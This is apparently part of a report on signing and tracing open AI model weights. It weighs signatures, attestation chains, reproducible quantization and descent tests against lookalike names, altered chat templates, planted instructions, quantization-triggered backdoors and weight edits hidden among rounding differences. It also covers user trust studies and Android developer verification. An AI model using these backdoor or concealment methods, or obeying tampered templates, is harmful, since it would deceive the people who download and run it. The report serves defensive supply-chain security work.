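The most familiar objection to signatures is that they can make a dangerous file look trustworthy. In the SolarWinds attack, discovered in 2020, attackers hid a backdoor in widely used business software. HiddenLayer notes that the altered code went unnoticed for months, partly because it had a valid signature.

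Supporters of signing largely accept its limits. Meiklejohn and colleagues write that a signature alone tells users nothing about what a model does or how its developer made it. The Coalition for Secure AI says signing doesn't guarantee performance, fairness or robustness. Google (2025) is more confident, saying users can trust a model if its developer signs it during training and everyone checks the signature at every later step. But this assumes nobody has compromised the computers used for training. Even then, users can trust only that they have the model the developer made.

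The timing of the signature matters for the same reason. If a developer waits until just before publication to sign a model, an employee could alter the weights first, and the signature would cover the altered version. The Coalition therefore recommends signing as soon as the model is finished and again at publication.

HiddenLayer replies that scanning and signing do different jobs. A scan looks for harmful content in one copy of a model, and a signature can show that a later copy is the same. That is probably the most practical benefit of signing for people who can't evaluate a model themselves, because they can rely on someone else's tests if they know they have the same files.

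A signature can also cover only some of a model's files. *Conjunctive Poisoning in AI Supply-Chain Applications* (2026) describes a common practice of signing the weights but not the templates and settings that come with them. An attacker can then change the template without invalidating the signature. Signing the complete set of files prevents this, but according to the paper, developers rarely do so on open hubs. GGUF has an advantage here because it stores the template in the same file as the weights, so one hash covers both.

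### Stolen accounts and missing signatures

With Sigstore, a developer doesn't have to guard a signing key for years, but still has to guard the account used to sign. Someone who takes over that account can produce signatures that look genuine. Hugging Face now lets people log in with a passkey, such as a fingerprint or a security key, which is harder to steal than a password. A passkey doesn't protect against a stolen access token, because a program with a token doesn't need to log in.

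Signing from an account separate from the hub is safer, because a thief with the developer's Hugging Face token could replace the model but not sign the replacement. The most convenient designs lose some of this protection. OpenSSF's *Case Study* (2025) describes an experiment in which Google's Kaggle site automatically signed each model under the uploader's Kaggle identity. Anyone who stole the uploader's account could also have signed models as that user, and an intruder with enough control over the site could probably have signed as any user.

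Supporters of signing rely mainly on the transparency log to deal with stolen accounts. The log gives developers a chance to notice a false signature, but people may download the model before the developers notice. It is less useful for identifying an attacker. In 2023, Google argued that signing would make attacks like PoisonGPT detectable, because an altered model would either fail verification or be traceable to the attacker. But the signature is traceable to an account, which an attacker can open under a false name.

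A signature check also has to handle unsigned models, since an attacker can delete a signature. Kliukovkin has proposed such checks for KServe, a system companies use to run models on servers. In strict mode, a model won't start if its signature is wrong or missing, or if the checking program crashes. A milder mode starts the model anyway and reports the problem. Kliukovkin intends that mode only for a transition period and says it provides no guarantee.

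In the strict mode, an attacker who can delete signatures can prevent models from starting. Kliukovkin considers that the right trade-off, and for a company it usually is. But a home user who can't start a model may just turn the check off.

An app could keep a list of developers that always sign their models, and reject an unsigned file only if it claims to come from one of them. Volunteers' unsigned builds would still work, and deleting the signature from a listed developer's model would no longer help an attacker.

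Even a valid signature from the right developer may belong to the wrong model. An attacker who controls the storage could substitute an older version with a known flaw, or a different model from the same company. Kliukovkin therefore proposes also checking the model's name and, where possible, its version, but the proposal has no settled way yet to ensure that the version is recent.

### Who signs models in late 2026

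Nvidia is the clearest example of a company that routinely signs its models. Since March 2025, it has signed every model it publishes in NGC, its own catalogue, and each has a "Signed" badge (Nvidia, *Bringing Verifiable Trust to AI Models*). Elsewhere, signing is experimental, optional or hard to find.

| Organisation | What it signs | What its software or site checks |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | All models it publishes in NGC | Hashes automatically; users check signatures by hand |
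| IBM | Granite models, as an experimental feature | Users check signatures by hand |
| Red Hat | Granite models that it distributes | Users check by hand, or companies can install an extra tool |
| Kaggle | Uploaded models, in a 2025 experiment | Signatures automatically, during the experiment |
| Hugging Face | Uploaders can sign their own changes | Few models have a signature to check |
| Ollama | No known scheme for publishers to sign | Hashes |

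Nvidia's *Model Signature Verification* describes a manual check in which users have to install two tools, find the exact version of the model, download the model, its signature and Nvidia's certificate, and then run the check. The certificate comes from the same service as the model, so an intruder who controlled that service might be able to replace the model, signature and certificate. A certificate saved earlier is therefore better evidence than one downloaded with the model.

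One of Nvidia's examples is Meta's Llama 3.1 70B. Nvidia signed this copy, so the signature proves that Nvidia published it, not that Meta made it. A user still has to trust that Nvidia started from Meta's weights.

Red Hat also publishes instructions for using its own key to check the Granite models it ships. For companies, it offers a tool that stops a program from starting if its model fails verification. The tool grew out of an open-source project, and Sigstore's *Trusting AI Models in Kubernetes* explains that the early version checked only programs an administrator had labelled for it. Red Hat's tool was still a technology preview in August 2026, according to Red Hat's *RHSA 2026:50911* (2026).

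Hugging Face has long let uploaders sign changes to a repository with GPG, an older tool that requires them to manage their own keys. Meiklejohn and colleagues cite studies from 2023 and 2024 in which fewer than 2 percent of models used it. There appears to be no newer figure, and no public count of how many models on the hub have an OpenSSF signature.

It is also unclear whether Alibaba, Meta, DeepSeek, Mistral and OpenAI sign the open-weight models they publish, since no public survey seems to cover them. The description of *No Unsigned Models in My Cluster*, a June 2026 talk at DevConf.CZ, says AI models are "almost never" signed and verified. That fits the other evidence, but it is an unmeasured impression from people promoting signing tools.

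Ollama identifies model files by their hashes. Versions before 0.1.34 didn't check that a hash was in the right format, a serious security flaw according to Mondoo's *CVE 2024 37032*. A hash check catches a damaged download but doesn't show who made the model.

Experience with other software suggests that optional signing rarely catches on. Python's main package collection let developers add GPG-style signatures, but few did, and users couldn't verify many of the signatures that existed. The collection eventually dropped the feature. Maven Central, a collection of Java software, requires signatures, so every package there has one, but the requirement doesn't make anyone check them.

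Even if every major developer signed its weights, most people who run models at home couldn't use those signatures to check their copies. Liu and Tsai (2026) point out in *What You Sign Is Not What You Run* that these people usually run compressed builds, which the developer's signature doesn't cover. A volunteer can sign a build, but a valid signature doesn't prove that the volunteer is honest.

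### Which incidents would a signature have stopped?

For each kind of incident, suppose the real developer had signed its model and the user's software had checked the signature before opening or running anything.

| Incident | Would the check have stopped it? | Condition or reason |
|---|---|---|
| Lookalike name, such as the fake Privacy Filter | Yes, with a condition | The software has to expect OpenAI's signature, not just any valid one |
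| Reused name, as in Unit 42's tests | Yes, with a condition | The software has to remember the original owner's signature |
| File replaced on the hub after signing | Yes | The attacker can't sign the new file as the developer |
| Altered build from a volunteer or impostor | Usually not | The person who altered the build can also sign it |
| Harmful original | No | The developer signs the harmful model |
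| Fake app | No | The attacker's program runs before any model is checked |

A signature helps against lookalike names only if users know whose signature to look for, which is a lot to expect. Someone who found the fake Privacy Filter on the trending list and wanted OpenAI's model could have checked for OpenAI's signature, but someone just trying a popular model might have accepted a valid signature from Open-OSS, the account that published the fake. A badge showing only that the model was signed could even have made the fake more convincing.

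A reused name is easier to handle, because software that has used a model before can keep a record of who signed it. A signature tied to an email account is a little weaker than one made with an ordinary key, because if the original owner also let its web domain lapse, a newcomer might be able to buy the domain and recreate the account.

Signatures work best against someone who replaces a file in a genuine developer's repository, as an intruder at the hub might. But there is no public case of an attacker swapping a major developer's weights under that developer's name, either in the July 2026 intrusion at Hugging Face or in the other attacks there. The attackers known to have spread malicious models published them from accounts they controlled, and they could have signed those models too.

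Signatures would not necessarily have protected users from Mir2k's uncensored builds of November 2026. If Mir2k had signed its models before replacing their templates, the change would have broken the signatures, but Mir2k could have signed the new versions too. Users could have avoided the builds by accepting only models signed by Alibaba, but that would also have ruled out honest uncensored builds.

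A signature cannot protect users from a model that was already harmful when its developer signed it. If a developer plants a backdoor that appears only after quantization, the developer's signature on the full-precision weights is still genuine. If someone later discovered the backdoor, the signature would make it hard for the developer to deny having published those files.

Only a signature on the app itself might help against a fake app, because the operating system can check that signature before the installer runs. A signature on the model wouldn't have helped BrowserVenom's victims, since the malware arrived with the app.

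## Can a record of origin survive compression and retraining?

If someone compresses a model, retrains it or merges its weights with those of other models, the developer's signature doesn't cover the resulting file.

Several kinds of evidence can link the new file to the original:

| Evidence | What it can show | Whom the user has to trust |
|---|---|---|
| Base model named on the hub | Where the uploader says the build came from | The uploader |
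| Signed attestation | That a named party vouches for certain inputs, tools and outputs | The signer, unless somebody repeats the conversion |
| Component list | Which models, data and software the maker says it used | The author of the list |
| Descent test | That two models are probably related | Whoever ran the test, and the test's error rate |

### What the uploader says

Hugging Face lets uploaders name the model they started from, but this is optional and nobody checks the answer. *modelDNA* (Bin Adil and Aamir, 2026) cites an earlier measurement that more than 60 percent of models on the hub have no parent listed. Some of those were trained from scratch, so they have no parent to list.

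The labels that do exist may be fairly accurate. Ritch (2026), in *Spanner*, compared the weights of models with those of their stated parents and found that 2 of 101 labels were inconsistent with the weights. A few other models were closer to a different model than to their stated parent. One was labelled as a cut-down version of the base model Qwen3-1.7B-Base, but its weights matched Qwen3-1.7B, the version trained for chat. That could easily be an honest mistake. The 101 labels were not a random sample of the hub, so they don't give its overall error rate.

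Even a correct label is weak protection, because an attacker who adds a hidden instruction to Qwen's chat template can still truthfully name Qwen as the base model.

### How problems spread to derived models

Missing labels matter most when someone discovers a problem in a popular model and wants to warn the people using models derived from it. *Vulnerable Models in the AI Supply Chain* (Nguyen, Le and Babar, 2026) used Hugging Face's labels to trace the relatives of 16,977 models on the hub that Protect AI had flagged as unsafe.

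| Recorded links | Number |
|---|---|
| Flagged models that name a parent | 3,765 (22.2%) |
| Of these, models whose parent is also flagged | 57 |
| Flagged models that other models name as a parent | 136 |
| Models derived from those 136 | 419 |
| Of these, models that are also flagged | 43 |

The count of 419 derived models is a minimum because it includes only models with a listed parent. The other 13,212 flagged models have none listed, so if one of them descends from a model that turns out to be harmful, the hub's records won't show it.

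One flagged model, distilbert-student, classifies text as positive or negative. It has more than 655,000 downloads, and its weights are stored in a pickle file. Nguyen and colleagues found 24 models derived from it, only four of which had switched to safetensors. Most of the 24 had not been scanned, but several had triggered warnings.

Most of these 24 models inherited a risky file format, which doesn't mean that malicious code spread to them. A flag is often a false alarm, and retraining normally saves the weights in a new file, which leaves behind any code hidden in the old one. A backdoor in the weights is more likely to spread, because it can survive retraining.

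Software would also have to read the better records. The researchers looked for recurring patterns in 1,156 Python files that used flagged models, and none of the patterns they found included a check of the model's hash or origin.

### An attestation chain for one 4-bit file

An attestation is a signed statement about how a file was made. The Coalition for Secure AI recommends adding a new signature, linked to the previous one, every time someone quantizes or retrains a model. In 2023, Google proposed that attestations for models follow SLSA (Supply-chain Levels for Software Artifacts), a specification already used for ordinary software. An SLSA record lists everything that went into a build.

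Qwen's own instructions for compressing Qwen3-8B have two main steps: convert the original files to a 16-bit GGUF file, then quantize that file. Between them, a volunteer can run the model on sample text to measure which weights matter most, a step known as calibration. A complete chain could look like this, with invented and shortened hashes:

| Step | Inputs | Tool and settings | Output | Signer |
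|---|---|---|---|---|
| Release | None listed | None listed | Original files, 5a11… | Alibaba |
| Convert | 5a11… | Version of the converter | 16-bit GGUF, c27e… | Volunteer |
| Calibrate | c27e… and sample text, 90fd… | Version of the calibration program | Calibration file, 71b3… | Volunteer |
| Quantize | c27e… and 71b3… | Version of llama.cpp, how it was compiled, and the format of each part of the model | 4-bit GGUF, e408… | Volunteer |

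The user's app would start from the last row. It would hash the download, get e408…, and find the signed statement that lists e408… as an output. It would then follow the inputs back to 5a11… and check Alibaba's signature on those files. The hash 5a11… has to cover the chat template as well as the weights, because the converter copies the template into the GGUF file.

If the volunteer started from a retrained copy and recorded this honestly, the chain would lead to a hash that Alibaba never signed. But a dishonest volunteer could compress altered weights and sign a statement that gives c27e… as the input, and all the hashes and signatures would still pass verification.

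A build service could run the conversion and sign the record, so that users rely on the service instead of the volunteer. Google noted in 2023 that existing services could handle training only if it didn't need graphics processors or similar chips. Llama.cpp quantizes models on an ordinary processor, so these services could probably handle compression much more easily than training.

These chains are still mostly a proposal. In September 2025 OpenSSF's tool could sign a model's files, but signed provenance statements were planned for a later release. A separate draft submitted to the IETF, an internet standards body, would record hashes of the source weights, the compressed file and the quantization program. Liu and Tsai point out that the draft doesn't require the calibration file, and that nobody can work out from a program's hash how to build an equivalent program on another machine.

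### Does repeating the conversion give the same file?

The other remedy is for someone else to repeat the conversion and compare hashes. This works only if two untampered conversions produce exactly the same file.

Liu and Tsai tested 16 combinations of processor, program build and compression type. For each combination, they ran the compression ten times on the same machine and got identical files every time. But files made on an Apple processor differed from those made on a standard PC processor for three of the four compression types.

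The difference comes from rounding. When calculating a × b + c, the program on the Apple machine rounded only at the end, while the program on the PC also rounded after the multiplication. The results can differ in the last digit, and this occasionally changes the step size for a block of weights and therefore the values stored in it. Changing one compiler setting made all four types identical on both machines, with no measurable loss of quality in the tested model.

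Liu and Tsai then tried to rebuild eight published files from four repositories by the uploader bartowski. They could reproduce only one from the information on the model pages, which left out the compiler setting and, for some models, the exact format of each part. A label such as "Q4_K_M" doesn't fully specify the format, because uploaders often store some parts of a model with more bits than the standard recipe. With both details supplied, seven of the eight files matched exactly on the PC and five on the Apple machine. The eighth was made with an older version of llama.cpp, whose output also depended on the type of processor.

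A volunteer also has to publish the calibration file itself. When Liu and Tsai recalculated a published file from the same text, the values typically differed by about 0.005 percent, which was enough to change 141 of the model's 335 blocks of data.

Outsiders could check many conversions, but uploaders rarely give them enough information. Among 198 of the most downloaded GGUF repositories, none fully recorded how the uploader had built the quantization program, and only 19 gave the version of llama.cpp. GGUF has no standard field for either. The source weights and any calibration file were available for up to 148 of the repositories, so for most of them the missing information would fit in a few lines of text. Debian, a version of Linux, shows that this kind of checking is possible, since independent rebuilds exactly reproduce more than 96 percent of its software packages.

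An exact match shows that the volunteer changed nothing during the conversion, whether or not anyone trusts that volunteer. A near match is much weaker evidence. Liu and Tsai found that an attacker could alter up to about 0.2 percent of the weights and hide the changes among ordinary rounding differences, and that a more targeted edit escaped their statistical check. Repeating the conversion also can't expose weights designed to misbehave once quantized, since an honest repeat reproduces the same bad behaviour.

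### Lists of components

SPDX and CycloneDX are standard formats for listing what a piece of software contains, and both can describe AI models. A list for a build of Qwen3-8B could name the original model, the calibration text, the version of llama.cpp and the licence.

Such a list is most useful after something goes wrong. *From Model to Trust* (Maruseac, 2025) describes a plan to combine component lists with signatures, model cards and SLSA records. A company could then search for every model trained on a dataset that turned out to be poisoned, ideally before using any of those models.

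A signature shows who wrote the list, but an author can omit a component because it is embarrassing or because they don't know about it. CycloneDX also doesn't require the calibration file that someone would need to repeat a conversion. Nguyen and colleagues consider component lists for AI immature, and suggest adding warnings that software can read and pass on to derived models. Such a warning about distilbert-student could have reached all 24 of its known descendants automatically.

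### Testing whether one model descends from another

Where records are missing or doubtful, researchers can compare the models themselves. Spanner does this with the weights. It measures how much the layers of two models overlap, on a scale from 0 to 1, and converts the result to an angle:

distance = arccos(overlap)

Identical models have an overlap of 1 and a distance of 0, while models with nothing in common have an overlap of 0 and a distance of about 1.57. When Ritch removed 4 of a model's 28 layers, the predicted overlap with the original was √(24/28), or 0.926, which gives a distance of 0.388, the same as the measured distance.

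Other tests need only a model's answers. *Stemma* (Zhang, Safronov and Martin, 2026) looks for multiple-choice questions on which the original model consistently picks a wrong answer that unrelated models rarely pick. Models derived from the original tend to make the same mistakes. In one example, a model derived from Qwen2.5-7B gave the same answer as its parent on 39 of 40 such questions, while a separately trained Qwen3 model matched on 10.

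An older method, from *Model Provenance Testing for Large Language Models* (2025), checks how often two models choose the same next word. In *Witness Overlap* (2026), Li, Zeng and colleagues tried it on 176 models from 16 families.

| Test | What it compares | Related pairs found | False matches among unrelated pairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Spanner | Weights | 82 of 83 | 1% |
| modelDNA | Samples of the weights | 13 of 13 | 0 of 107 |
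| Stemma | Answers | 86 of 98 | 1% |
| Model Provenance Testing, on Li's models | Answers | 146 of 160 | 1 of 2,400 |
| Model Provenance Testing, on Stemma's models | Answers | 19 of 98 | 1% |

The same method found 91 percent of related pairs in one study and 19 percent in another (last two rows). The Stemma study often gave the original model plain text but prompted its descendants through a chat template, which changed their answers. Older methods did much better when every model received plain text. A published error rate may therefore not apply to a model that people use through a chat app.

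A 1 percent false-match rate is tolerable for checking one stated parent, but comparing a model of unknown origin with 1,000 unrelated candidates would produce about ten false matches. modelDNA had no false matches in 107 pairs, but its true rate could still be nearly 3 percent.

Weight comparisons become less reliable as people change a model more heavily. Ritch measured these distances from the original, some of them on only one or two pairs of models:

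| Change to the model | Distance |
|---|---|
| 8-bit quantization | 0.020 |
| Ordinary retraining (median) | 0.141 |
| Merging with another model (median) | 0.146 |
| 4-bit quantization | 0.258 |
| 3-bit quantization | 0.528 |
| Making each layer narrower | 1.056 |
| Long further training on new text (median) | 1.441 |
| Removing parts, then distillation | 1.565 |
| Unrelated models (median) | 1.568 |

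The one related pair that Spanner missed was a larger Llama model and a small one that Meta had cut down from it and then trained on its output. *From Representations to Computational Trajectories* (2026) reports that some weight-based tests also weaken clearly after extensive retraining. Merged models are hard to trace too, because most tests look for a single parent, according to *Provable Model Provenance Set for Large Language Models* (2026). Given a list of likely parents, however, modelDNA recovered the proportions in one three-way merge to within about 0.01 of the published recipe.

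The middle of the table shows the more serious limit for someone downloading a 4-bit build. Compressing a model to 4 bits moved it further from the original than ordinary retraining typically did. Bin Adil and Aamir warn that at 4 bits or fewer, modelDNA can't distinguish a plain compressed copy from a lightly retrained one. An attacker could retrain Qwen3-8B to add a backdoor and then compress it, and a descent test would still correctly report that the build comes from Qwen3-8B.

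These tests can therefore expose a build that isn't based on Qwen, but they can't show that a build is a faithful copy. They are better suited to disputes about who copied whose model. Even in those disputes, a developer may be able to disguise a model's origin, and neither Spanner nor Stemma has been tested against deliberate attempts to do so.

### Official quantized builds

A compressed build from the original developer avoids much of this difficulty because no outside party converts the model and the developer can sign the exact file people run.

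IBM publishes GGUF builds of its Granite models, as Alibaba does for Qwen3-8B. The next closest thing to a developer's own build is a copy from the llama.cpp team. According to llama.cpp's conversion guide, the team compares a converted model's output with the original's before publishing it under the ggml-org account. That should catch most conversion mistakes, though users have to trust that the team ran the comparison.

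"Official" can also refer to the library rather than the developer. *Broken on Arrival* (2026) tested 305 builds from Ollama's official library and found seven that didn't work. The researchers rebuilt five of the seven and found that none was a corrupted file, although an earlier version of the study had blamed faulty conversion. A build can evidently come from the right source and match a careful rebuild but still fail to work.

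Even technical users often choose a repackager's copy. *Benchmarking LLM-Guided Control-Plane Policies for Backend Fault Isolation in HAProxy* (2026), a study of AI for managing server traffic, used 15 GGUF files, of which three were IBM's own Granite builds and 12 were Unsloth's versions of Qwen, Gemma and OpenAI models. All 15 were 16-bit files, so the researchers weren't using Unsloth to get a smaller model. They listed the repository, version and download date of every file, so others can fetch the same ones.

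Developers could improve matters by publishing and signing the two or three compressed sizes that most people use. Volunteers could then concentrate on unusual sizes and retrained versions, and publish the details that others need to repeat their work.

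## Can any of this protect people who are not experts?

An official build with a valid signature protects people only if they check the signature or their software does it for them. Few people who just want a chatbot on their laptop know what a signature is. The participants in the available studies of how people choose models were engineers and researchers, so the best evidence about everyone else comes from older systems, mainly encrypted email and web browsers.

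### What people rely on when they choose a model

Jiang, Synovic and colleagues interviewed 12 active Hugging Face users for *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse* (2023). Most were engineers, and each had published between 4 and 2,500 models. Almost all considered popularity important when choosing someone else's model. One took "lots of downloads" as a sign that a model was worth trying, and another thought popular models were usually better maintained. The interviewees also tended to choose models from large companies such as Google and Meta.

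Only three of the 12 mentioned security or privacy risks, while ten complained about missing information and nine about models that performed differently from their descriptions. Even the hub's ninth most downloaded model at the time, with 6.9 million downloads a month, had no description.

These engineers also typically downloaded several candidates, retrained them and compared the results, which can expose a poor model, though probably not a backdoor. A home user is more likely to ask a few questions and keep the model if the answers seem good. The hub has also grown from about 63,000 models at the time to more than 3 million now, so people probably rely even more on shortcuts such as download counts, which attackers can fake.

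The survey by Digregorio and colleagues had similar respondents. Of the 53 people whose answers they analysed, 33 specialised in AI, nine in cybersecurity and 11 in related fields. Thirty-nine said that security scanners on hubs such as Hugging Face would make them more comfortable loading a model. In the researchers' test, Hugging Face had labelled two malicious files "Safe".

Names also seem to influence trust. Turning on Keras's "safe mode" raised respondents' average comfort by 3.3 points out of 10, while turning on PyTorch's restricted loading setting, "weights_only", raised it by only 1.1. Yet safe mode is the one Google's security team considered unreliable. The researchers think the names may explain part of the difference, but the PyTorch setting also requires people to get the model's code separately, which may have worried them.

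With safe mode on, four of the nine cybersecurity specialists still worried about hidden code, compared with four of the other 44 respondents. Based on these small numbers, it seems that knowing a lot about AI doesn't make someone good at judging whether a download is safe.

Siddiq and colleagues read over 600 online discussions about models that come with their own code, and concluded that many developers didn't understand what they were agreeing to when they let that code run. Home users can't be expected to understand any better when an app asks them the same question.

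### What happened when software asked people to check

In the late 1990s, researchers tested whether ordinary people could use PGP, a program for encrypting and signing email. Twelve experienced email users each played the coordinator of a political campaign and had 90 minutes to send a secret itinerary to five colleagues, signed and encrypted. Only four managed it, and three accidentally sent the secret unencrypted.

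The most relevant part for models is how participants decided which keys to trust, because someone checking a model's signature has to make the same decision. Eight participants obtained their colleagues' public keys, but only three expressed any concern about whether the keys were genuine. None of those three used the labels PGP provided to help them decide.

The failure rate doesn't apply to checking a signature, which is easier than creating keys and encrypting a message. PGP's design was also confusing, and better software might have helped. But more than 15 years later, researchers watched pairs of people try a modern PGP tool built into webmail and concluded that it was still unusable for most people.

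One result from the original test suggests a better approach. Everyone who managed to decrypt a reply also checked its signature, because PGP did both in one step, though the researchers couldn't tell whether anyone noticed the check.

Web browsers provide much larger experiments. Some companies bought a website certificate that required the issuer to confirm their legal identity. Browsers then displayed the company's legal name next to the web address, much as Hugging Face displays a badge for a verified organisation. Visitors to a fake bank site were supposed to notice that the bank's name was missing.

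Thompson, Shelton and colleagues (2019), in *The Web's Identity Crisis*, tested this in Google's Chrome browser. For two weeks in January 2019, Chrome hid the company name from 1 percent of users and showed it to another 1 percent. Each group included millions of copies of the browser.

| On websites with the special certificate | Name visible | Name hidden |
|---|---|---|
| Forms submitted per 100 page visits | 43.45 | 43.49 |
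| Saved credit cards used per 100 suggestions | 55.52 | 55.91 |
| Downloads started per 100 page visits | 3.77 | 3.44 |
| Site information panel opened per 100 page visits | 0.25 | 0.02 |

Chance could explain the differences in the first three rows. People did click the name more often than the plain padlock, perhaps out of curiosity or by accident, since it took up more space. Only one of 20 popular sites showed a clear effect, with about 14 visits per user when the name was hidden and 19 when it was shown.

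Thompson and colleagues also showed 1,242 people in the US and UK a picture of a PayPal or HSBC login page. Some saw the company's name with the wrong country, such as Russia or Brazil. No more than 8 percent of any group mentioned anything odd about the country, and some of those who noticed were still comfortable logging in. In another survey, more than 1,000 people saw a Google login page at a suspicious address, and none of the tested ways of highlighting the address made a significant difference.

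*Measuring Identity Confusion with Uniform Resource Locators* (Reynolds, Kumar and colleagues, 2020) found that people were confident they could tell who runs a website from its address, but that disguised addresses fooled them. Telling Open-OSS/privacy-filter from openai/privacy-filter takes the same kind of careful reading as checking a web address.

The Chrome experiment is strong evidence that people overlook a missing identity label, but it couldn't measure how many would have trusted a fake website, because all the websites were genuine. Someone choosing an unfamiliar model might also look more carefully than someone returning to their own bank's website.

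A missing badge is even less noticeable on a model hub, because so many honest publishers don't have one. In 2022, Jiang and colleagues found that only 199 of Hugging Face's 6,243 organisations (3.2 percent) were verified, though the share may have risen since.

The evidence from email and browsers suggests that most people won't review models themselves, even if an app displays all the information they need. LM Studio said in 2025 that users should do this review.

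### Letting the software check

If people don't check signatures, software could check every download for them and interrupt only when something is probably wrong. Phones already do this for apps. Android refuses to update an app unless the new version's signature matches the installed version's, which protects even people who don't know the check exists.

An automatic check works even if the person downloading a chatbot never thinks about security. Automation isn't always better than a well-designed manual tool, though. When researchers compared manual and automatic versions of a program for encrypting webmail, people found both equally easy to use and avoided mistakes equally well. But people testing secure email already know that security matters, while someone downloading a chatbot is thinking about the chatbot.

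Warnings have to be rare, or people will learn to ignore them. If an app showed every warning from the four scanners that Ali and Case tested, someone who tried 50 models from the hub would see about three, nearly all of them false alarms.

Signature checks should cause far fewer false alarms if the app applies them only to developers known to sign their models. A file from one of those developers that nobody has tampered with will normally pass, but it might fail if the download was damaged or the developer changed its signing account without telling the app's makers. The app can retry a damaged download before showing the user anything.

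An app probably shouldn't show a green badge when a check succeeds, because people could take the badge to mean that the model is safe. It could show nothing instead. Chrome's developers similarly announced in 2018 that they would gradually remove the signs that marked websites as secure and treat security as the normal state. Thompson and colleagues also recommend prominent warnings about danger over small signs of approval.

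When a downloaded model fails a check, the app should offer a copy of the same model that passes. People who get only an error message still want the model, and may turn off the check or download the model elsewhere.

Automatic checks also help only people whose software includes them. Digregorio and colleagues found that after a version of Keras with critical security fixes came out, some versions from 2023 were still downloaded far more than most newer ones. Automated systems may account for many of those downloads, but the fixes can't protect anyone who keeps installing an old version. Home apps that update themselves would avoid much of this problem.

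The hardest decision is whose signature to accept. To recognise a genuine Qwen model, an app needs a list that connects the name Qwen with Alibaba's key. Whoever maintains the list can make mistakes, favour business partners or leave out small developers. An app could let people choose a list from an organisation they trust, but most would probably keep the default.

An app can avoid the list by remembering who signed a model the first time, but this doesn't help with a first download.

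### Five designs compared

Several protections, including signature checks, work for users without expertise. Each shifts work from users to someone else, and some also let that party control which models people can use.

| Design | Who has to act | Cost in openness | Who decides which publishers count | What it would miss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic signature checks | Developers sign models and app makers build in the check | Unsigned builds become harder to find or use | The app maker, or whoever supplies its list | Harmful models from accepted signers |
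| Curated catalogue | An app maker or hub selects and tests models | New and unusual models arrive late or never | The catalogue's editors | Problems that the editors' tests don't reveal |
| Verified publisher names | Publishers prove their identity to the hub | Volunteers without a company or domain become less visible | The hub | Harmful files from verified or hijacked accounts |
| Safe formats only | App makers and hubs refuse pickle files and custom code | Some old and very new models won't load | Nobody | Altered templates or weights, and scripts that people run themselves |
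| Restricted permissions | App makers and operating systems limit what the app can reach | AI agents can do less on their own | Nobody | Wrong answers, and commands that people copy into another program |

Safe formats and restricted permissions are the easiest protections to justify because nobody has to decide which publishers to trust. Apps that accept only GGUF files already keep out pickle files. In software that uses Python, refusing custom code would affect few models.

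Those few can be important, though, because they include new designs that the main software libraries don't support yet. Most home users can wait for that support, but researchers often can't, so an app for researchers needs a way to allow the code.

Restricted permissions could limit the damage from a bad model that passes every other check. For ordinary conversation, an app only needs to read the model file, use the processor and display text, so it can run without access to the user's browser passwords or, after the download, the internet. An app without permission to run commands couldn't have carried out the instruction hidden in timdedid's models.

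Agents are harder to restrict because they need some access to be useful. If Fogel and colleagues' shopping agent had been allowed to contact only the shop, the customer's card details would not have reached the researchers' server. But a person who wants an agent to compare prices across the web can't set such a narrow limit.

Permissions also wouldn't have stopped Mir2k's attack, because an app's limits don't apply to a command that the user copies into Windows.

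A curated catalogue is probably the best choice for people who want a model that works. Since downloads are concentrated on a small share of repositories, a small catalogue could satisfy many people. Fifty models in three sizes each would be 150 files, few enough for the editors to compare every template with the original and test every compressed build.

A delay before listing new models would also help, because fakes succeed when people are eager to try a new model. But a catalogue has to contain exact files, or at least their hashes, because an attacker can take over a name, as Unit 42 demonstrated. Editors can also have commercial reasons to prefer some developers, and even an excellent model may find few users if it isn't in the default catalogue.

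Verified names would help more if apps used them to order search results. The Chrome experiment suggests that people won't notice when a badge is missing, but they are likely to choose from the first few results. Putting verified publishers first would make lookalikes harder to find, even for users who don't know about the badge. But it would also push honest volunteers down the list, unless the hub offered individuals a free way to get verified.

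### Google's identity checks for Android developers

Google is starting to require everyone who makes Android apps, including those who don't use its store, to verify their identity and register their apps. If they don't, people can't install their apps in the usual way on certified Android devices, meaning those Google has approved.

Android's developer verification rules took effect on September 30, 2026, in Brazil, Indonesia, Singapore and Thailand, for apps from participating stores. *Android developer verification will reach every install source* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that Google will start extending the rules to every country in January 2027. They will apply first to apps from seven distributors, including Google Play and Samsung's Galaxy Store, and over the following months to apps from any source. Google says the apps registered so far account for more than 99 percent of Android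 installs.

Google wants identity checks on developers to stop criminals from returning under a new name each time it catches them. *Android developer verification* (Forsythe, 2026), the company's explanation of the scheme, reports over 90 times more malware from sources outside Google Play than in the store. That is a good reason to be careful with other sources, but it doesn't show how much of the malware an identity check would stop. Some criminals will probably use stolen or borrowed identities.

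The scheme has exceptions. Students and hobbyists can share an app with up to 50 devices without paying a fee or showing government identification. Experienced users can still install unregistered apps, but they first have to change a developer setting, confirm their identity on the phone, restart it and wait 24 hours (Keverenge, 2026, *Android's controversial new sideloading rules are officially here*). They can then allow such apps for seven days or indefinitely.

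Google's one-day wait is a good safeguard for people who aren't experts because it doesn't require them to understand certificates. Google designed it to disrupt scams in which someone pressures a victim into installing an app immediately. The delay gives the victim time to think or ask a friend. It is less useful for someone who is willing to wait for an app and doesn't know it's fake.

Many independent developers oppose the scheme. In February 2026, more than 30 organisations signed an open letter to Google, including the Electronic Frontier Foundation, the Tor Project, Nextcloud and F-Droid, a store for open-source Android apps. In the text published by Nextcloud (2026), they object to Google controlling apps distributed outside its store. Volunteers may not want to give Google their identity documents, activists may be in danger if a government obtains those documents, and developers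 in countries under sanctions may be unable to register. A developer suspended by mistake could lose every normal way of distributing an app.

The signatories also wrote that Google had presented no evidence that Android's existing protections were insufficient. Forsythe's malware comparison appeared about five weeks later, but without the underlying data, so outsiders can't check it. The concern about a single point of control seems stronger, because it holds even if the scheme reduces malware.

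Google's registration rules are a particular problem for F-Droid, which distributes apps by many independent developers and says it can't make them register. Neowin's *Google's shocking developer decree struggles to justify the urgent threat to F-Droid* explains that F-Droid also can't register the apps itself, because that would take exclusive distribution rights from their developers. An F-Droid board member warned in 2025 that the rules would create a "choke point" (Ticong, 2025, *Open-Source Android Apps at Risk Under Google's New Decree*).

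F-Droid is still open, and in September 2026 it was preparing its biggest update in a decade (Mehta, 2026, *F-Droid's biggest update in a decade is coming despite Google's sideloading crackdown*). Some developers are refusing to register. The makers of NewPipe, an app for watching YouTube without ads, have told users how to keep installing it (Mehta, 2026, *NewPipe, other open-source apps are preparing users for Google's sideloading crackdown*).

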